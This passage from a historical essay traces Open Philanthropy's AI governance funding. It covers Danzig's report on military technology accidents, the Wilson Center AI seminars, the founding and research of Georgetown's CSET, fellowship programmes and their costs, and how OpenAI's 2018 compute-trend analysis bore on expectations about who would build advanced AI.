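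Cyber weapons can create similar pressure. They often exploit a particular flaw in a particular target, so if the other side starts to repair the flaw, the attacker has to use the weapon or lose it. The number of ways for countries to misread each other also grows faster than the number of countries. Two countries form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45.

Pentagon officials had promised that a human would always make the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought this safeguard had little value and would become less useful over time. An officer who has to decide whether to retaliate for a cyberattack relies on computers to identify the attacker. If they identify Russia as the attacker when it was North Korea, human approval will not prevent the mistake. As Breaking Defense recounted, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as hostile in 2003, its operator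 did not override it in time, and the jet's two crew members died.

Danzig wanted the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems that would do less damage when they failed. His most demanding recommendation was to work with America's opponents on shared controls, reporting systems and treaties, since an accident with a pathogen or an AI system in one country could harm people in other countries.

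He also reproduced a checklist from Jason Matheny, who ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Before starting a program, Matheny asked how long a rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence agencies might misinterpret the program. Eight months after Danzig's report came out, Matheny was running Open Philanthropy's new think tank.

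### Speeches and seminars

Danzig had already drafted his manuscript when Open Philanthropy first supported him, in August 2017. The $260,000 grant let him revise and publish it, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Toner, who was still at Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy broadly agreed with Danzig about accidents and emergent risks, and thought his experience made him particularly well suited to raise them with the national security community. It gave another $400,352 in September 2018 so that he could keep talking to American officials and also reach security leaders abroad.

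These grants paid more for spreading an argument than for developing one, and the argument did reach some relevant officials. According to CNAS, the speakers at the June 2018 launch included an IARPA program manager and an office director from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But officials who agree to discuss a report in public may already be sympathetic to it.

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a research institute chartered by Congress, $400,000 over two years for a series of AI policy seminars. Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would inform decisions in Washington and help to "identify and empower influential experts".

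The money was almost certainly for the Wilson Center's AI Lab. *Artificial Intelligence Lab* describes six weekly sessions for mid-level and senior staff, with separate series for Congress and the executive branch. Staff learn how machine learning works, discuss bias, national security and China, and try out some of the methods on computers. Uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm matters less for this kind of teaching, because someone who advises a senator on an AI bill is better off knowing how a neural network learns, whichever policy turns out to be right.

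One participant said the course helped an office decide whether to sponsor AI bills, though the Wilson Center (2020) chose that comment for a press release. Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to make two more grants in 2020, totaling $864,980. According to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*, it then gave $2,011,251 over two years, five times the original grant.

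In April 2025 the Trump administration put nearly all of the Wilson Center's roughly 130 staff on leave, according to Reuters' *Trump administration shutters DC foreign policy think tank Wilson Center* (2025). The course seems to have moved to Meridian, another Washington non-profit, which runs very similar AI Labs and reports 1,500 alumni of its technology courses since 2016.

### The case for a new think tank

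Officials who had taken a six-week course would still need someone to ask about questions that came up a year later. Open Philanthropy predicted that if AI research continued to progress quickly, governments would face more frequent demands to act. They might spend heavily on AI or regulate it, and the effects would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. For instance, a rule requiring tests before release might prevent accidents or merely burden harmless products, depending on which systems it covered. Open Philanthropy therefore thought that well-informed policymakers would be one of the key factors in whether AI benefited society broadly.

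The prediction was right. Since 2022, for example, the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Matheny had already told Georgetown University in 2019 that demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than the supply.

The claim that advice was what governments lacked is more debatable. Officials may understand the dangers of an arms race and still join one because they expect a rival to do the same. Danzig's example of 1914 gives some support to the funder's view. The Kaiser's generals told him the truth about their plans, but by then it was too late to make better ones. Advice on military technology has to arrive while people are still designing it, so it made sense to set up a source of advice early, even though officials might ignore it.

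Open Philanthropy also agreed with Danzig that people in national security and foreign policy often focused too much on superiority. It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these much worse.

### Matheny and his team

Open Philanthropy thought Matheny was uniquely qualified to lead the think tank. He had government experience, a seat on the national commission and a good understanding of several emerging technologies. He had also worked in global health for many years and co-founded New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research on growing meat from cells. Staff believed he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. They checked his reputation with leaders in defence, intelligence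 and policymaking. These leaders praised him but spoke on background, so outsiders can't assess their reasons.

Open Philanthropy had relied on similar reasoning about OpenAI's leaders two years earlier. Shared values probably mattered more this time, because a think tank has no investors to satisfy and no product to launch. But it needs officials to keep reading its reports, which creates a different pressure.

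Most of the founding team had worked in or for the government, so they had the policy experience that the Oxford institute lacked. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's appeals court.

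Toner became the director of strategy. After leaving Open Philanthropy, she had lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Dafoe's group at Oxford. Her appointment put a former Open Philanthropy employee in a senior role at the recipient of its largest AI grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed her former job, but only as one of the team's strengths. It did not discuss whether having worked with her might have affected Muehlhauser's judgement when he investigated the grant.

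### Three goals and five years

Georgetown's new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) focused initially on AI. Its three main goals were to follow technology around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers, to offer practical policy options in reports and briefings, and to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs.

The five-year term explains much of the sum. People with secure jobs in government or at a university are unlikely to join a think tank that has money for only one year. Long-term funding also affects what researchers study. Murdick later said that CSET could let its experts pursue the most important topics because it was not tied to short-term projects. But the long term gave Open Philanthropy fewer natural occasions to change course if the early work disappointed it.

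Georgetown was a sensible host for a center meant to be close to officials. Many of its graduates worked in policy, and it was chosen over several other leading universities partly because of its role in Washington. Open Philanthropy called the grant the best chance it expected to see for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of in AI.

### The reservations, and what had changed since 2016

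Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it could easily be too early to give useful advice, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. CSET might also lead to premature regulation by drawing attention to AI. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its support. Like any new organisation, CSET would probably run into unexpected problems.

The worry about timing was serious, because a year after the grant Muehlhauser still had no concrete list of policy goals for Open Philanthropy to pursue. CSET's researchers would therefore be advising officials on questions that their own funder could not answer. They could still correct factual mistakes, as Ding had done at Oxford, and they would be well placed to help if someone later worked out better policies. The grant makes most sense as a way to put them in that position before a crisis, since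 doing so takes years.

Open Philanthropy's caution about regulation barely changed between 2016 and 2019. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulation would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, and that experts on misuse might provoke it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had much the same fear about CSET, but expressed it a little more mildly, writing that heavy government involvement "could be premature". It trusted Matheny's team to share its caution and communicate carefully.

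The main change was a new opportunity. In 2016 Karnofsky already wanted an institution that could advise on whether and when to intervene, but he knew of few grants that were ready to make. By 2019 a respected official was ready to run such an institution. Open Philanthropy was also more certain that demands for government action would grow, and if governments are going to act anyway, bad advice becomes a bigger danger than unwanted attention.

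Although Open Philanthropy sometimes treated attention as a danger, it hoped that the Wilson Center's seminars would "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)*. Interest from people who have just spent six weeks learning about AI is probably safer than most, but a foundation can't choose who takes up an issue once it becomes prominent.

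### Whether a security think tank would feed the race

Basing the work in national security had a drawback. Open Philanthropy feared arms races, and people who work on national security spend much of their time asking how their own country can stay ahead. An analyst who wants the Pentagon to read about AI accidents may first have to write about how to beat China. If officials give more attention to the writing about competition, the center may gradually do less of the work Open Philanthropy wanted.

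Some of CSET's titles make this objection more convincing. One of its early papers was called *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Its first spring symposium, held in 2025, was called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, according to CSET (2026). Danzig had wanted the United States to help its opponents control their technology, which is hard to combine with keeping them dependent.

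The best reply is that these officials would buy military AI and set export rules whether or not a foundation paid anyone to advise them. Open Philanthropy thought they already cared too much about superiority. Outside advisers would struggle to change their minds. Matheny had a better chance because he had already used his checklist to get a research agency to consider, before it built anything, whether the work might be stolen, misunderstood or regretted.

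This is a good reason to talk to security officials, but it does not settle what to tell them. An adviser who helps them race more efficiently could do more harm than no adviser. One defense of CSET's work on keeping America ahead is that a comfortable lead gives American developers time to be careful, much as Hoffman thought it would for DeepMind. But Danzig expected new technology to spread soon after its invention, which is a reason to doubt this defense. The case for CSET's work on China therefore depends partly on whether chips are an exception, because they are much harder to copy than software.

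### Chips, talent and China

CSET had two employees in December 2018 and launched publicly in February 2019. By its own count, it published its first papers in September 2019, gave its 200th briefing for policymakers in May 2020 and published its 50th piece of analysis in September 2020. The briefings averaged about three a week between the launch and May 2020.

Much of the early research was about computer chips. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote a report for CSET on chips designed for AI, and found that companies increasingly used them to reduce the high cost of training some systems. Chips are physical goods, so a government can restrict exports of them, or of the machines that make them, much more easily than it can restrict an algorithm. Khan also wrote a paper on American chip exports to China.

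CSET also studied the chip workforce in *The Chipmakers* (2020), which used Department of Labor records from 2010 to 2018 to examine the skilled foreign workers whom chip companies sponsored for permanent residence. These workers came from a wide range of academic fields, so an immigration rule that favoured only electrical engineers, for example, would miss many of them. CSET recommended keeping immigration routes open, spending more on education and research, and adding targeted protections against the transfer of technology to other countries. Open immigration and technology protection can conflict, because officials may disagree about whether a foreign engineer is a valuable recruit or a security risk.

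The center made several recommendations on visas in 2019 and 2020. According to CSET, the Biden administration took similar steps in January 2022, though that alone does not show that the center's advice led to them.

For its work on China, CSET translated original documents and collected large amounts of data, including more than 55 million patents by the end of its third year. It also applied this expertise early in the pandemic, when it led technology companies, philanthropists and government bodies in creating CORD-19, a database of 44,000 scholarly articles that researchers could search with machine learning for answers about Covid-19.

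Research on chips, talent and China helps officials understand who can build advanced AI and how quickly. It has less to do with accidents, which were a large part of the reason for the grant. CSET did more on accidents with money from the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a two-year, $2 million grant in November 2019 for research on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations.

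### More money and a change of leader

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, when Matheny still led the center. He left for a White House post the next month, which Open Philanthropy had said would make it reconsider its support. Murdick became director in July, and in August Open Philanthropy gave another $38.92 million over three years.

Open Philanthropy explained the August grant in a few sentences and did not mention Matheny. Staff did not publish an explanation of why they remained confident without him, though they may well have reconsidered in private. CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and produced more than 120 reports, so it probably depended on him much less than it had in 2019. His new job also fitted one of CSET's original goals, to prepare people for important positions in government.

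CSET announced the new funding as $42 million, which probably includes a separate $3.33 million grant from Open Philanthropy for a study of biological research that people could misuse. Open Philanthropy had now committed a total of about $105 million to the center, more than three times what it gave OpenAI.

In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Murdick described the first grant as "basically a risk" and the new one as validation of the center's work. Open Philanthropy knew that work well, so its decision to renew is some evidence of the work's value. But it was evaluating a project it had already chosen to fund, and an independent review would be better evidence.

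### The center in 2026

Toner became interim head of CSET in September 2025, replacing Murdick, and CSET's *Our Team* page listed her as executive director by July 2026. She leads about 50 people, roughly as many as the center had in 2021.

In its plans for 2026, CSET still gives a prominent place to the American and Chinese technology industries and to the responsible use of AI for national security. The center has also become more interested in the questions that first drew Open Philanthropy to AI. It held a closed workshop in summer 2025 on AI systems that do AI research, and it planned to expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced systems in 2026.

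Chips remain a major subject. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five kinds of methods for checking where exported chips are, and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough.

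The signal method measures how long a message takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. They still warned that signal timing has serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement. Members of Congress had already proposed a law requiring location checks, so CSET was advising on the practical details of a measure the government might soon adopt.

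## Fellowships and scholarships

The same few people appeared repeatedly in these grants. Toner, for example, went from Open Philanthropy to CSET and then to OpenAI's board. A field with so few people can use only a limited amount of money, so Open Philanthropy also paid to train newcomers and to advise people still choosing a career.

### The case for funding people

Paying to train someone, rather than to promote a particular law, lets a funder wait until people know more before judging which laws would help. This is an advantage if, as Muehlhauser thought, it is often unclear whether a policy would do good or harm.

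Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would do 100 units of good in half of all plausible futures and 100 units of harm in the other half. Passing it today has an expected value of (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 100) = 0. If a well-trained official instead decides later, with more evidence, and judges correctly three times in four, the official would pass the law in 75% of the good futures and 25% of the bad ones. The expected value would then be (0.5 × 0.75 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.25 × 100) = 25. If the official is right only half the time, it falls to zero.

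In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky argued that no one could be certain when transformative AI would arrive or what form it would take. He therefore preferred work that seemed "robustly likely to be useful", and his main example was increasing the number of people who thought about the risks. His "pipeline building" fellowships were for machine learning specialists, and he planned no equivalent for lawyers or civil servants.

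By 2020 Muehlhauser was applying the same idea to governance. He wanted to find capable people who cared about making transformative AI go well, and to give the field other lasting assets, such as professional networks and ways for people to show they were qualified.

The problem with this argument is that people have their own plans. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning can make AI safer or just more powerful, and a policy adviser may end up defending whatever an employer already wants to do. Whether funding people does good or harm therefore remains uncertain and depends on their judgement and motives, which is presumably why Open Philanthropy looked for applicants who shared its priorities.

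### Doctoral students in machine learning

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was the clearest result of the 2016 plan. It supported doctoral students in machine learning and was not a policy programme. Muehlhauser left it off his list of governance grants.

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy chose seven students from more than 180 applicants and expected to spend about $1,245,000 on them over five years. In May 2019 it chose another eight from more than 175 applicants and expected to spend about $2,325,000. Both sums were estimates because tuition and exchange rates could change. Open Philanthropy had at one point put the cost of the first class at $1,135,000.

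According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, each fellow received a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research expenses each year, plus tuition and fees, through the fifth year of the doctorate. The foundation let fellows decide which research was most valuable, and they could change topic, move to another university or take an internship anywhere. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year. Staff thought an applicant's motives and reasoning could be more revealing than immediate research plans.

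Some fellows already worked on problems close to the funder's concerns. Ruth Fong studied how to explain what happens inside neural networks, and Smitha Milli studied how a system could learn what people want even when they behave irrationally. The connection was less obvious for others, whose research could make AI more powerful without necessarily making it safer. Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale single networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns.

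The fellowship continued through a 2022 class and then paused. By my count, its five classes together had 40 students and were expected to cost $8.7 million.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy also recommended about $159,000 over two years in scholarships for two AI researchers. This scheme was smaller than the fellowship and separate from it, but it was also meant to increase the number of people working on technical safety.

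### Money for policy careers

The first comparable funding for policy careers came almost two years after the first AI fellows. In its newsletter of 10 October 2019, Open Philanthropy (2019) advertised funding for "study and training related to AI policy careers" and invited applications for the next AI Fellowship class, due by 25 October.

The policy awards are dated March 2020, so they don't appear in the table of grants for 2016 to 2019. Good Ventures' *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* gives the original amount as $594,240. Recipients returned $700 in September 2020, leaving $593,540.

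Recipients could use the flexible funding to explore a policy career or to pursue one they had already chosen. According to Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*, staff had made offers to a few more applicants and were waiting for answers, in some cases because the applicant didn't yet have a place at graduate school. The public record of the awards doesn't include the number or names of recipients.

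Applications for the Technology Policy Fellowship closed on 15 September 2021, and the first placements began in summer 2022. The fellowship placed each fellow full-time in Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank, and provided training and mentoring. Junior fellows went to think tanks for six months, extendable to a year. More experienced fellows had 12-month placements, extendable to two years.

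In its announcement, Open Philanthropy said it would give more weight to applicants' personality and ability to communicate than to what they knew. Staff reasoned that they could teach someone how congressional committees work but would find it much harder to change how that person dealt with colleagues. They also wanted "translators" who could move between technical researchers and policymakers.

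Washington already had programmes of this kind, such as TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it aimed to place fellows in very similar government offices but particularly wanted people who shared its focus on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Its critics later asked whether a private foundation should have such fellows in government.

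Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the first 15 fellows, of whom ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity rather than AI. One of the AI fellows went to CSET, a think tank the foundation already funded.

Before 2020, Open Philanthropy supported new people in AI policy mainly through institutions. It paid for UCLA's two fellows, a training programme at Oxford, and staff training at Georgetown and the Wilson Center. It had no scheme of its own for people who wanted to enter the field by another route.

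### Career advice from 80,000 Hours

The charity 80,000 Hours tried to reach talented people before they had decided to apply for a fellowship, with free career advice online and in person. Open Philanthropy gave it a total of $6.4 million in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The 2019 grant, by far the largest, was for two years, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours*.

Most of this money did not go to AI policy, but Muehlhauser included the charity's career guides, podcast episodes and job listings on AI governance among the work he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome. One episode was an interview with Dafoe about his group at Oxford.

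The charity measured its success in "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". One unit was meant to be about as valuable as a pledge through Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Bigger changes counted as ten units and smaller ones as a tenth of a unit. The charity counted about 1,500 units from 2011 to November 2016, some 900 of them in 2016, at an average cost of £472 each.

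Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, was fairly confident that at least half of these units were meaningful and valuable. If exactly half were, each one cost £944. If half of the people behind those would have changed their plans anyway, the cost of each change the charity caused rises to £1,888. That could still be good value, but the share who would have changed anyway is my assumption, and the true share might be much higher.

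Beckstead's team had much the same worry. Open Philanthropy (2017) called some of the charity's documents "salesy" and thought they gave the charity too much credit. Many of the people it influenced had also been influenced by other parts of the effective altruism movement, which might have led them to the same careers a little later. Several of the charity's biggest successes seemed to have come from personal networking, which would be hard to scale up.

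Open Philanthropy planned to give the charity the smallest of three amounts in 2018: $1.25 million, whatever the charity raised from other donors in 2017, or enough to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. Staff expected the grant to be at least $750,000. Open Philanthropy reported that the amount raised from other donors was the smallest of the three, so the grant was only $510,000. A matching rule lets a funder see whether others think a charity is worth supporting. The next grant was more than nine times as large, so the foundation was evidently no longer tying its support to what others gave. In 2020, a committee on effective altruism grants decided the amount.

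### What each programme cost per person

| Programme | People | Amount | Length | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fellowship, 2018 class | 7 | $1,245,000 | up to five years | $178,000 |
| AI Fellowship, 2019 class | 8 | $2,325,000 | up to five years | $291,000 |
| Technical AI scholarships, 2018 | 2 | $159,000 | two years | $80,000 |
| AI policy scholarships, 2020 | not public | $593,540 | not public | unknown |
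| Technology Policy Fellowship, 2022 cohort | 15 | $2,869,940 | six months to two years | $191,000 |

These averages are a poor guide to value for money because the programmes paid for different things. The AI Fellowship covered tuition as well as living costs. The Technology Policy Fellowship's total includes grants to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme, so the average fellow may have received much less than $191,000.

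The programmes also differ in length. If every member of the 2019 class was funded for four years, the AI Fellowship cost about $73,000 per person per year. If every policy fellow stayed for one year, that programme cost $191,000 per person per year. The two AI Fellowship classes are also hard to compare with each other, because a third-year doctoral student had fewer years left to fund than a new one, and because three of the seven fellows in 2018 were at European universities, compared with one of the eight in 2019.

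### Where the recipients went

A few of the fellows have had prominent careers. In the year he received the fellowship, Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before answering. Aditi Raghunathan, who was studying how to make machine learning reliable when someone tries to fool it, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Lisa Einstein, a policy fellow at the federal cybersecurity agency, became its first chief AI officer in 2024.

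Gomez and Brown illustrate the problem with funding people under uncertainty. Both helped make AI more capable, and Open Philanthropy hesitated over policies because of questions like whether that was good or bad. But their careers are easy to trace because they are prominent, so they are weak evidence about the other fellows. Open Philanthropy's announcements describe people at the time of their selection, and I know of no public study of what became of them.

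Even a complete list of recipients' careers would not show what the money changed, because the foundation chose people who were likely to do well without it. Brown and Chris Maddison, both in the 2018 class, already had best-paper awards, and Maddison had helped to found the AlphaGo project. The AI Fellowship was also open to students who had other funding, so some recipients would probably have finished the same doctorate anyway. For them, the fellowship could have changed at most what they worked on and whom they knew.

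The policy fellows were not typical either. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, Joseph Keller had been a science fellow in the federal government and since covered AI legislation for the American Psychological Association. Di Cooke had been a research fellow at GovAI. Krystal Jackson had already worked at CSET, the think tank where she was about to be placed.

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of a class of eight go into safety research, and 70% of the applicants who narrowly missed out do too. The fellowship then accounts for about 0.8 of a researcher. At the cost of the 2019 class, that is $2.9 million for each additional researcher, ten times the average in the table. With classes this small, one person's change of plan would substantially change the result,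 so the foundation would have to follow several years of applicants to learn much.

The Technology Policy Fellowship would be harder still to judge because its organisers defined success so broadly. They hoped that some fellows would stay in policy, but they also saw value in a fellow learning that government was a bad fit and going to work on AI governance at a technology company. Since either outcome could count as success, a list of the fellows' later jobs can't show whether the programme worked.

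## Where the funder expected AI to be built, and whether that explains the grants

Open Philanthropy could train policy fellows without deciding whether government or AI companies would matter more, because a fellow who disliked government could take a job at a company. Its largest grants were harder to justify without a view on that question. A seat on OpenAI's board was worth $30 million only if a company like OpenAI had a good chance of building transformative AI. Spending $55 million on advice for Washington made most sense if officials were going to have a lot of influence over how people built or used the technology.

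Open Philanthropy's published writing contains much stronger evidence that in 2017 the foundation expected companies to build advanced AI than that by 2019 it had come to expect governments to take over. Both would have to be true for this change in forecast to explain the grants.

### Three pictures of how AI might be built

In the small-team breakthrough scenario, a small group finds a key insight and builds advanced AI without great resources, perhaps before outsiders know it is possible. A funder can't predict which group's board to join, and governments may get no warning. The best preparation is probably to spread knowledge of the risks widely among researchers, so that whoever succeeds already knows about them.

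Alternatively, only a few well-funded labs might be able to gather the money, talent and equipment to build AI. The likely builders would then be identifiable years in advance, so a funder could try to influence them through a director, their staff or shared safety standards, and a regulator would know whom to regulate.

In a state programme, a government runs the project itself or takes charge of the companies, much as the United States ran the Manhattan Project. Officials, rather than company directors, then decide on testing and use. Rival states are likely to respond with their own programmes.

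These scenarios can overlap. A sudden breakthrough could happen inside a rich lab, and a government could regulate a lab for years before taking it over. Expecting a few brilliant ideas to be enough for transformative AI therefore does not imply expecting a small team to build it, a distinction that is easy to forget when reading what Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016.

### What Open Philanthropy wrote about each

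Karnofsky first encountered the small-team scenario in an extreme form. In an account of his changing views that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he recalled that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well ahead of anyone else. He had taken this as a sign that they were unrealistic about their abilities. He gave up several of his old objections to the institute there, but did not say he had changed his mind about this one.

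He came closest to describing the scenario in May 2016, in Open Philanthropy's main post on the cause. He wrote that the risks would be greater if AI improved quickly and unexpectedly, and that this could happen if a fairly small number of conceptual breakthroughs proved to have very general uses. He added that it might not happen. He was discussing how much warning society would get, and did not say who would make the breakthroughs.

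Karnofsky's companion post that month suggests he was thinking of rich organisations. He listed the heavily funded labs that had started since 2010. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, Vicarious had reportedly raised $72 million, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. He also named Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab and Baidu's lab in Silicon Valley, and quoted a prominent researcher who thought industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the 1950s. But he used the list to argue that forecasters who extrapolated from past progress might be expecting AI too late, and drew no conclusion from it about who would develop AI first.

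Open Philanthropy made its clearest statement about who would matter in March 2017, when it explained its grant to OpenAI. Staff wanted to get close to one of a "small number" of organisations in industry, which they defined as outside both academia and government. They thought such organisations would be especially important if industry gained ground on academia as AI advanced. They also forecast that OpenAI would probably be very influential if transformative AI came within 20 years. That forecast covers only an early arrival and doesn't rule out a large role for governments.

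Dewey was more even-handed in his talk later that year. He worried about how "influential actors", meaning both governments and companies, would react to the prospect of advanced AI. Either might start a race, or gain a strong advantage and use it against most people's interests. Influence might also shift between countries or between industries. He gave no view on which of these was most likely. He wanted experts who could work out what each actor should do in different scenarios, so that nobody had to invent a strategy "in a panic at the last minute".

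Open Philanthropy's concern about states came before its interest in labs. When it first investigated the cause in 2015, it worried about military and political uses of AI, and it asked how far the methods of nuclear weapons policy funders would apply to AI. At that stage, it saw states mainly as users of the technology and as rivals to each other.

In its 2019 explanation of the Georgetown grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected more pressure on governments to fund or regulate AI, but it did not predict that a government would build transformative AI or take over a lab. Its argument for the grant holds just as well if private companies develop all transformative AI.

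Some of the people it paid came closer to describing a state programme. Dafoe showed AI researchers a slide quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had warned in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" in which people cut corners on safety. Hassabis thought this would be an especially hard problem once national governments were involved. Another of Dafoe's slides, on national strategies, showed a draft American report on China's investments in US technology. But a grantee's slides are only indirect evidence of what the funder believed, and Hassabis was describing a coordination problem more than predicting who would win.

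Open Philanthropy had one fairly definite expectation on record, that a few labs would matter a great deal if AI came early. It had been concerned with governments since 2015, so it is hard to treat the 2019 grant as evidence that it had changed its mind about them.

### What the funder said about computing power

In 2026, the usual reason for expecting a few labs to dominate AI is the cost of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Hardly anyone can afford to train the strongest models. Open Philanthropy did not make this argument for choosing OpenAI in any of the explanations it published in 2016 and 2017.

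In his 2016 background post, Karnofsky said that past improvements in hardware had been a key factor in making deep learning usable, and he mentioned heavy spending on hardware as a reason to be less surprised by AlphaGo's victories. He gave little weight to forecasts of when computers would match the brain's processing power, but he would have thought differently about his 20-year forecast if computers that powerful had clearly been several decades away.

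All of these remarks are about how fast AI might improve. To conclude from them that a few labs would dominate, Karnofsky would have needed to add that training would become too expensive for most organisations. He didn't say this, even though the same post lists six heavily funded labs.

In 2017 the foundation chose OpenAI and DeepMind for their aims, results and researchers, and did not mention hardware. Karnofsky gave much the same reason at the June 2017 event that GiveWell transcribed, saying that many of the best people and jobs in AI were in industry, along with most of the prestige and cultural influence. This argument was about talent, and talented people can resign and start a competitor, as several at OpenAI did. Governments can control chips much more easily, so an argument about compute would more naturally have led the foundation to focus on Washington instead of the labs.

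Staff may have believed more than they published. They warned that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain their full thinking on the size of the OpenAI grant. OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and Karnofsky was about to join their board. He may well have learned of this need soon afterwards, but that would not show it was a reason for the grant.

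### "AI and Compute"

The argument about cost became much easier to make in May 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every few months.

They measured the total computation used to train a single model, because they thought this was the best guide to how powerful the best models were. Measuring the speed of one chip would have left out the effect of using thousands together, and measuring the size of the biggest data centre would have included machines doing other work. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine performing 10^15 operations a second for a day, or nearly 10^20 operations.

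*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of OpenAI's analysis, shows how Amodei and Hernandez reached their figures. AlexNet was the image-recognition network that helped make deep learning popular in 2012. Its creators trained it on 90 passes through 1.2 million images, and each image needed about 0.75 billion combined additions and multiplications. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by two to count the additions and multiplications separately, and by three to include the step in which the network adjusts itself. This came to about half a quintillion operations, which they gave as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

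They checked this figure against the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. If the chips did useful work a third of the time, the total was 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is very close to that figure. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, needed more than 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, or about 18 doublings in a little over five years.

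OpenAI later revised its estimate of the doubling time for AI training compute from 3.5 months to 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording. Amodei and Hernandez had compared this growth with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which they took to mean a doubling every 18 months and a 12-fold increase over the same period. The revised version uses a two-year doubling time for Moore's law, which reduces that increase to sevenfold. OpenAI also added results going back to 1959 and found that AI compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012. The main finding did not change, but the gap between growth in AI compute and ordinary chip progress became slightly larger.

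OpenAI aimed for figures accurate to within a factor of two or three, an error that matters little when the total growth is 300,000-fold. A bigger limitation is that it looked only at well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. The trend therefore describes the experiments that used the most compute, and is weak evidence of what an ordinary researcher was doing.

Better chips explained some of the growth in compute per run, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars to buy. If it cost $5 million, compute per run kept growing tenfold a year, and the price of computing halved every two years, the hardware for the largest run would cost about $1.8 billion three years later. Few universities or start-ups could pay that, and a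 foundation the size of Open Philanthropy could not.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) called the growth in AI compute "astoundingly fast" and examined what would follow if it continued. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, since the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI also suggested that governments consider giving academic AI researchers more money, because some kinds of work were becoming expensive.

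There was also some evidence for the small-team scenario. OpenAI listed several important results that had needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a ten-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used. A small group could still have an idea that changed the field. But the transformer group worked at Google, and turning its idea into the systems people now use took far more compute.

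### Chips and the Georgetown grant

Open Philanthropy could easily have heard about this analysis. Amodei was one of its technical advisers, and AI Impacts, which summarised the finding the next day and later published Carey's article, was a grantee. The Georgetown grant followed eight months later, so it is plausible that the new evidence about compute helped persuade staff that governments, which can control chips, would be important.

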